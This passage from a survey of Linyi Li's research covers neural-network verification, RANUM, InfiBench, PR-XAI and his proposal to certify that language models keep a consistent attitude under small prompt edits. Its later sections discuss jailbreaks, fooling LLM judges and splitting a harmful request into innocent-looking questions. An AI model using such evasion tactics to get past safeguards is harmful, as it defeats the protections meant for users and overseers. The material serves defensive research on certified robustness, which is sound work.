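GCP-CROWN tightens the bounds with cutting planes, which integer programming solvers have long used. Linyi Li was fourth of eight authors on the 2022 paper, so credit for the method belongs first to Huan Zhang, Shiqi Wang and Kaidi Xu.

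An integer program gives each unstable unit a switch z, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a unit with input x between −1 and 2 and output y, the rules are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2z, y ≤ x + 1 − z.

If z is 0 or 1, these rules allow only the true output. To save time, solvers first let z take any value between 0 and 1. At x = 0, setting z = 1/3 allows y = 2/3, which is exactly the slack of the upper line.

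A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every real state of the network satisfies but some of these fractional states do not. In the tiny network, let a and b be the outputs of the first and second units, and let z be the second unit's switch. If the second unit is on, a equals b + 1. If it is off, b is 0 and a is at least 0. The inequality a ≥ b + z therefore always holds. The second unit's output is at most 1, so b ≤ z also holds. Together they give

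m = 1/2 + a − 2b ≥ 1/2 + z − b ≥ 1/2,

which is the exact answer, without any splitting.

Earlier versions of bound propagation couldn't use such a cut because they had no variable for the switch. Zhang and colleagues derived a version that accepts any linear inequality between the inputs, outputs and switches of any layers. It gives each cut a multiplier β of at least zero. In the example, the program adds β(b + z − a) to the margin. This term is never positive in a real state, so the bound stays valid for any such β, and the program can search for the β that gives the tightest bound. It tunes the slopes α in the same way.

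The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial solver. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that general solvers, though usually slow, could settle some hard problems with almost no branching because their cuts were so good. They switched off CPLEX's branching and had it generate cuts on the CPU while the GPU ran branch and bound. The search adds new cuts as they arrive, without waiting for the solver. It also handles the easiest cases first, so that the harder ones can use the stronger cuts generated later.

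The oval20 benchmark has 100 problems for each of three small CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 problems. The table compares it with β-CROWN, which is the same program without cuts.

| Network | β-CROWN: average time | Unsolved | Average branches | GCP-CROWN: average time | Unsolved | Average branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
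| Base | 118.2 s | 3% | 208,018 | 4.1 s | 0% | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.3 s | 2% | 116,913 | 3.0 s | 0% | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 0% | 41 | 3.9 s | 0% | 111 |

Each unsolved problem counts as a full hour in the averages, so three of them account for 108 of the 118 seconds on the Base network. Most of the gain therefore came from a few hard problems.

The oval21 benchmark is harder. It has 30 problems with a limit of 12 minutes each, and attacks succeed on three, so at most 27 are provable. The best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11. GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the paper's results table, or 22 according to its text; the share of timeouts fits 23. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Zhang and colleagues used their own desktop computer and took the other tools' results from the competition's data.

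They also examined the cuts themselves. Of the 270 comparisons between classes in oval21, 39 needed more than simple bound propagation. For each of these, CPLEX produced an average of 1,683 cuts, nearly all of which linked units in different layers. The cuts raised the average bound by 0.51 from −2.54, which was enough to prove only four of the 39 without branching. Cuts therefore mainly shorten the branching search and seldom replace it.

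On seven other networks, the share of pictures that GCP-CROWN proved safe was 1 to 16.5 percentage points below the accuracy under attack. The method was also limited to ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues thought cuts designed for neural networks might be stronger than those from a general solver.

### α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

GCP-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that several universities developed together. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for the multipliers that let bound propagation account for splits.

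VNN-COMP gives all tools the same problems on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2022 and has been 150 since 2023. The organisers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

α,β-CROWN had already won in 2021, before it included general cuts. It won again in 2022 against ten other teams. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, list Li as one of its eight developers. On a new sample of 30 oval21 problems, it proved 25 and the runner-up, MN-BaB, proved 19. MN-BaB also used constraints on several units at once, but only of a restricted kind, so this result is good evidence for general cuts.

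Li and Huan Zhang co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2023, when the tool came first of seven in the competition's fourth edition (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). The main addition that year was branch and bound for units other than ReLU. This allowed the tool to check, for example, a network that predicts flows in a power grid, whose equations contain sines and cosines.

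The competition has since grown. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The best tools again combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, as α,β-CROWN does.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks. It scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400 in the regular track and a full 600 in the extended one, with one incorrect result. It still included GCP-CROWN, but Li was no longer on the team, which Zhang now led with his student Xiangru Zhong at Illinois. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and 574.0 points. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It uses the adjustable slopes from α-CROWN.

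Li still had a small part in the 2026 competition as one of the five people who proposed the MetaRoom benchmark. It tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room when a robot's camera moves very slightly, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

### RANUM and invalid numbers

RANUM, of which Li was the first author, deals with a more mundane kind of failure. If a network divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero, it returns infinity or "not a number" instead of a prediction. The defect lies in the network's design, so every network that somebody trains from that design inherits it. A program that checks the design must therefore allow for all valid weights as well as all valid inputs. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, RANUM handles three tasks,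 which a real classifier with two inputs illustrates:

1. Detect a possible defect. Suppose the inputs, weights and biases all lie between −10 and 10. Each weighted sum of the two inputs then lies between −200 and 200, and adding the bias widens the range to ±210. The next step turns these scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. The program then takes their logarithms, and since the range includes 0, RANUM flags the operation.
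2. Confirm it with a failing test. The computed range may include values that never occur, so RANUM searches for weights and an input that cause a real failure. Here it found some that give scores of 100.9 and −100.9. The smaller probability is about 10⁻⁸⁸, which the computer rounds to zero. RANUM then constructs a training example that would produce such weights.
3. Suggest a fix. RANUM looks for limits on certain values that make the failure impossible. In this case it could restrict the inputs to between −1 and 1, or keep the numbers entering the logarithm above 10⁻³⁸.

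The training example is the most original part. One training step changes the weights by the gradient times a fixed learning rate, so RANUM can work out which gradient would lead to the bad weights. It then searches for an example that produces that gradient, using a technique that attackers developed to reconstruct private training data. The test assumes that somebody trains the network for a single step on that example alone. Li and colleagues chose this set-up because it lets a developer trace the failure to its cause. But it shows only that a failure is possible, and ordinary training may never lead to it.

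To find a fix, RANUM starts with the widest possible limits and narrows them by a tenth at a time, shifting their centre as it goes. It stops when its range calculation proves that the operation is safe. Developers also used limits in 12 of the 13 past fixes that Li and colleagues examined.

The trial covered 79 known defects in 63 real programs. RANUM detected all 79, while the best earlier tool, DEBAR, found 48. DEBAR couldn't handle programs whose sequence of operations depends on the data, as is common in the PyTorch library. RANUM individually tracks the values that determine the sequence and groups the others to save time.

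Li and colleagues then ran the search for a complete failing test, including the training example, ten times per defect. RANUM succeeded in 733 of the 790 runs and took 17 seconds on average. Random search succeeded in 649 and took 334 seconds. All of RANUM's failures involved six defects, four of which it never confirmed. In four of the six, operations such as taking a maximum gave the search little or no gradient to follow. The other two were divisions that fail only if the divisor is almost exactly zero. A developer therefore can't assume that a flagged defect is harmless just because RANUM has found no test for it.

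RANUM found fixes for all 79 cases in 54 seconds total when it could limit both weights and inputs. It fixed 72 when it could limit only the weights, and just 37 when it could limit only the inputs. The inputs-only result matters to people who use somebody else's network, since they can usually control only what they put in.

Li and colleagues also compared RANUM's fixes with those of human developers. They found the original projects for 53 of the cases and judged that 13 needed no fix, for instance because the weights never change. In the other 40, they rated RANUM's fix as better than the developers' or equivalent in 37 (equivalent in seven), and as worse or impractical in three. The 37 include cases in which the developers had proposed no fix, and others in which the developers' fix worked in practice but came without a guarantee. In two of the three where RANUM did worse, the developers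 had added a millionth to the number entering a logarithm, which prevents the failure without interrupting training, whereas RANUM's limit can interrupt it. In the third, RANUM restricted some weights so severely that the network could hardly have learned anything useful.

### Certified accuracy in 2023 and 2026

The 2023 records for certified accuracy, such as 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, were for the whole field rather than for Li's own methods.

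More recent figures for CIFAR-10 come from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained for the 2026 competition and described as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results appear in the report by Ladner and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and all radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

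| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
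| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At radius 8/255, the best of these networks is about five percentage points below the 2023 record. Closing the gap would require changes to the networks and their training, because certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8% even if a faster verifier proved every undecided picture safe. At radius 2/255, computing time matters much more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN left 14% of its pictures undecided, so that network may be the more robust of the two.

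## Simon Fraser University and the move to language models

After certifying much smaller networks during his doctorate, Li began working on language models full-time in August 2023, when he joined ByteDance in Bellevue, Washington, as a senior research scientist. According to his curriculum vitae, he spent the year on evaluation and on data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. His main publication from this period is InfiBench, which tests how well language models answer programmers' questions.

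### InfiBench

Most programming benchmarks at the time evaluated models by running tests on short pieces of code the models wrote. Programmers also ask why a tool won't start or which setting to change, and answers to those questions can't be checked just by running them. For *InfiBench*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected 234 questions of many kinds, in 15 programming languages, from the question-and-answer website Stack Overflow.

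Li and colleagues started with 23.5 million questions and kept the 1.09 million that had an accepted answer and at least three answers with positive votes. Keeping only recent, frequently viewed ones left 17,402. Five specialists at the company then chose questions from a random sample, rewrote them in the short style people use with chatbots, and wrote scoring rules for each one. An earlier version, InfiCoder Team's *InfiCoder-Eval*, had 270 questions in 18 languages. Li and colleagues removed 36 after a trial on more than 30 models revealed faulty scoring rules and left three languages with too few questions.

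Many benchmarks use a strong language model as the judge. Li and colleagues avoided this because of the cost and because they worried about privacy and bias. InfiBench instead uses four mechanical checks, sometimes in combination:

- Keyword matching, for 57% of questions, looks for terms that a good answer should contain.
- Unit testing, for 19%, runs the model's code.
- Blank filling, for 12%, has the model complete a template and compares each blank with the accepted words.
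- Text similarity, also for 12%, measures the overlap with a reference answer.

One question asks how to style the direct children of an element in Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. The scoring rule checks for a particular pattern of symbols that Tailwind has supported since version 3.1. GPT-4 answered that Tailwind had no direct way to do this, so it scored zero.

To test the rules, human experts compared 100 pairs of answers. Among the pairs with a clear preference on both sides, InfiBench agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time, and GPT-4o as judge agreed 77.8%. Li and colleagues found that long, helpful-sounding but wrong answers were more likely to fool GPT-4o. However, the experts had also written the rules, which probably favoured InfiBench, and the authors' statistical confidence in the difference was only a little over 80%.

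Li and colleagues tested over 100 models, giving each one ten tries at every question and counting the best. In mid-2024 GPT-4 led with 70.64%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 65.49%. Newer models have long since replaced both. Stack Overflow's own accepted answers scored 52.90%. The researchers took such results as a sign that a model could not score well by memorising the website, but the results may also mean that the rules reject some good answers.

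The comparisons between related models have aged better. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 41.32% on InfiBench, slightly more than a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion. Extra training on Python raised the smallest Code Llama model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, from 33.5% to 38.4%, but lowered its InfiBench score from 37.62% to 32.89%. Among open models, InfiBench scores rose steeply with size up to about 40 billion parameters and then levelled off. Li and colleagues did not settle on a cause, and because the largest models came from different developers, the effects of size and training can't be separated in these data.

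### The TAI Lab

In August 2024 Li became a tenure-track assistant professor in the School of Computing Science at Simon Fraser University, on its Burnaby campus near Vancouver. He founded the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TAI) Lab the same year. The lab's stated aim is "fully Trustworthy and Aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and the lab describes alignment as a reliable fit with human values. The lab studies how large models acquire and store their abilities, which should help explain their failures, and develops certified remedies for those failures.

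The first doctoral students, Peng He and Zhe Wang, joined in September 2025. Peng He works on explaining neural networks through their internal structure and aims for provable guarantees. TAI Lab also lists Wenxiang He and Xiaohe Hu, now master's students at the university, among the people Li has mentored. In June 2025 the lab received a Discovery Grant from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), with a supplement for early-career researchers.

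Simon Fraser University's page on Li lists his teaching interests as deep learning and language models, trustworthy machine learning and security, and software engineering with AI. In 2021, he helped design a new graduate course on logic and AI at Illinois as its lead teaching assistant. He has also been an area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of submissions, for the three main machine-learning conferences (ICML and NeurIPS for 2025 and 2026, and ICLR for 2026 and 2027).

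Li has continued to publish on certification since the move, for instance on systems with several sensors, but much of his work is now on language models. TAI Lab lists preprints he co-wrote on prompts for code generation, on merging several models into one and on fairness. In July 2026 Li announced three papers, at ICLR, ACL and ICML, about testing language models and explaining AI. His homepage names only the ACL paper, PR-XAI.

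### PR-XAI and the words behind a decision

PR-XAI estimates how much each word contributed to a network's classification of a text, such as labelling a film review positive. It applies to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer it computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. A token with a large weight did not necessarily influence the result, because the information drawn from it may have had no effect on later layers.

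Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, therefore treat the network as a web of links and apply PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The most successful version of PR-XAI works as follows:

1. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in that weight. Replace negative products with zero. Each layer has several parallel sets of weights, so average over them.
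2. Build a graph with one node for each token at each level of the network, and use the averages as the strengths of the links between neighbouring levels. The sentence "It is cute." has six tokens, counting the full stop and two special markers. With the input and six layers, this makes 6 × 7 = 42 nodes.
3. Repeat the update x ← 0.85Px + 0.15v until the scores settle. Here x holds the scores of all the nodes, P describes how each node passes its score along its links, and v is a fixed distribution that gives every node a starting share.

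Each update reduces the remaining error by at least 15%, so the scores settle quickly. This guarantee applies only to the calculation and doesn't prove that the highest-scoring words were the ones that mattered to the network.

Azarkhalili and colleagues tested that by masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measuring how far the network's confidence in its original answer fell. A larger fall suggests a better explanation. The table gives the average fall in percentage points for PR-XAI and for the best of 13 other methods on each data set.

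| Data set | PR-XAI | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 43.7 | 44.3 |

The four gains were statistically significant, but all were below one point. PR-XAI had a clearer advantage on long texts. In a separate test on IMDB reviews, its lead over KernelSHAP, the closest competitor on average, grew from 0.5 points for the shortest group to 2.0 for the longest. It was also good at identifying unimportant words. Masking the lowest-scoring tokens in IMDB reviews reduced confidence by 1.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the next-best method.

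PR-XAI explains text classifiers but does not yet work on models like GPT, which generate text from left to right. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so the links all run in one direction and PageRank gives the later tokens too much importance. Azarkhalili and colleagues plan to look for a correction. For now, the method cannot explain the chatbots that raise most of the safety questions Li discusses.

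### Control of advanced AI

Li sees certification partly as a way to keep AI under human control. In the closing pages of his dissertation, he called "fully controllable AI" the ultimate goal but admitted that no certificate covers unforeseen threats. In his *Research Statement*, he attributes "serious safety and social threats" to the lack of trustworthiness in deep learning systems already in use.

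He spoke more directly about future AI in a 2025 talk at the AAAI conference, which had chosen him for its New Faculty Highlights programme. In the slides, *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, Li gives two reasons to care about trustworthy language models. One is their effect on society today. The other, "maybe more importantly", is human control after the arrival of AGI or even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He doesn't estimate when such AI will arrive or describe how people might lose control.

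Li lists several reasons why language models are hard to certify. They have billions of parameters, and he considers methods based on computed bounds suitable mainly for networks with fewer than a million. Text is also discrete and varies in length, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. An attacker can change a prompt in many ways, and a model can misbehave in many ways, some of them hard to notice. Li adds that people question the value of such research, and he thinks researchers should respond by demonstrating practical dangers, as they did with physical attacks on image classifiers.

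### A proposed test and possible routes to a proof

For images, the field made progress by agreeing on a simple problem, namely small changes to pixels. Li wants an equivalent for language that has a clear meaning, is not trivial, leads to widely useful methods and tests the model itself rather than the filters around it. He proposes starting with a detailed and explicit prompt x and requiring that

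attitude(x′) = attitude(x), for every x′ that differs from x in at most ε% of its tokens.

An attacker may add, remove or replace tokens anywhere. The slides do not define "response attitude", but it probably refers to whether the model complies, refuses or hesitates. The wording of the answer could then vary freely.

A proof of even this simple property would have to cover a huge number of cases. With ε = 5, an attacker could replace ten tokens in a 200-token prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁶³ ways to do so.

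The condition that prompts be detailed and explicit matters because replacing "prevent" with "cause" in a short medical question could make a harmless request dangerous, and a good model should then change its attitude. A few edits are less likely to reverse the meaning of a long prompt that states its purpose several times, although a larger ε would bring the problem back. The property also covers only consistency, so a model that complied with every harmful request would satisfy it. A developer would need separate evidence that the model's original attitude was right.

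Li suggests combining two approaches to a proof. One is to build smoother networks. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz function computes the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and the result is 2. Then no change to the input of length less than 2 can reverse the decision. Li had already worked with Xiaojun Xu and others on a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention, the part of a transformer that computes attention weights. But replacing a word can greatly change a network's numerical input, and the effect can spread to every later token, so Li also proposes capping and reweighting attention to limit how much one token can affect the rest.

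The other route is aggregation. Li regards step-by-step reasoning as a natural form of aggregation within a single answer, similar to the vote in randomized smoothing. He compares it to people stopping to read and think more when they are unsure. The comparison with smoothing is so far an analogy, since the noisy copies in smoothing are independent, while each reasoning step depends on the steps before it, so one early mistake can affect everything that follows. Li's suggestion of more independent groups of sub-networks would address part of this problem.

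All of this is still a proposal. In the abstract that AAAI published, Li promised "some preliminary results" on certifying language models, but the slides contain none. According to the slides, work is ongoing to test whether models that satisfy the property are also more trustworthy in other respects. As of August 2026, Li's homepage listed no paper that carried out the proposal.

### The case against, and certificates by others

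Li's slides refer to a much more pessimistic paper about the field by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They first posted it as "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", and the 2026 version is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" for language models, because nobody has formally defined harmful output or set a meaningful limit on what the attacker may do. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can be a role-play or a long conversation that has little in common with any starting prompt.

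Robustness is also harder to evaluate in language models. Automated attacks on image classifiers are strong enough to give a useful upper limit on robustness, but in the evidence that Rando and colleagues reviewed, human attackers still did better than automated searches against language models. A language model may therefore appear robust only because the search was poor. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool that model. Li's proposal has the same difficulty, since any proof about "attitude" needs a precise rule for recognising it. InfiBench could use keywords because experts wrote rules for each question, but writing such rules for arbitrary requests would be much harder.

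Rando and colleagues nevertheless recommend almost the same next step as Li. They want researchers to study narrow, formal problems and mention jailbreaks with "bounded sentence modifications" as a possible example. Li's ε% rule defines a problem of this kind. The two sides disagree more about past progress on images. Li calls the problem "almost solved" for handwritten digits and describes the results on CIFAR-10 as "good" at the small radius of 2/255, while Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved after a decade of work. The 2023 record of about 40% at the larger radius of 8/255 supports the more cautious view.

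A narrow guarantee would also not prevent some serious attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that a person can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. A model could respond consistently to small edits of each question and still reveal the dangerous information piece by piece.

Other groups have produced certificates for language models, but each depends on a restricted threat or an additional assumption. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes only that the attack then has a small probability of success. Both guarantees apply only to attacks that such changes usually defeat.

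Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify predictions against changes such as replacing words with synonyms. They group altered prompts by meaning and filter out those whose meaning has changed too much, which gives larger guarantees with less computation than earlier certified methods. Text has no natural equivalent of Gaussian noise, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly deletes parts of the user's message instead. It keeps the developer's instructions fixed, assuming the attacker can't reach them.

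Long answers are another difficulty. Like COPA, which deals with learning agents, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers attacks that tamper with training data. A vote among separately trained models works for a single label, but in generated text each token affects all later ones, so a proof about the tenth token is invalid if the attacker can change the third. Requiring every token to stay the same would be too strict, because an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless. This is a good argument for a property like Li's, which concerns the kind of response rather than its wording.

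*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, rather than changes chosen by an attacker. These random changes shift the average output of a model's internal components, and correcting the shift recovers much of the lost performance without retraining. The correction also increases the share of examples that the method can certify. The paper leaves long-form text to future work.
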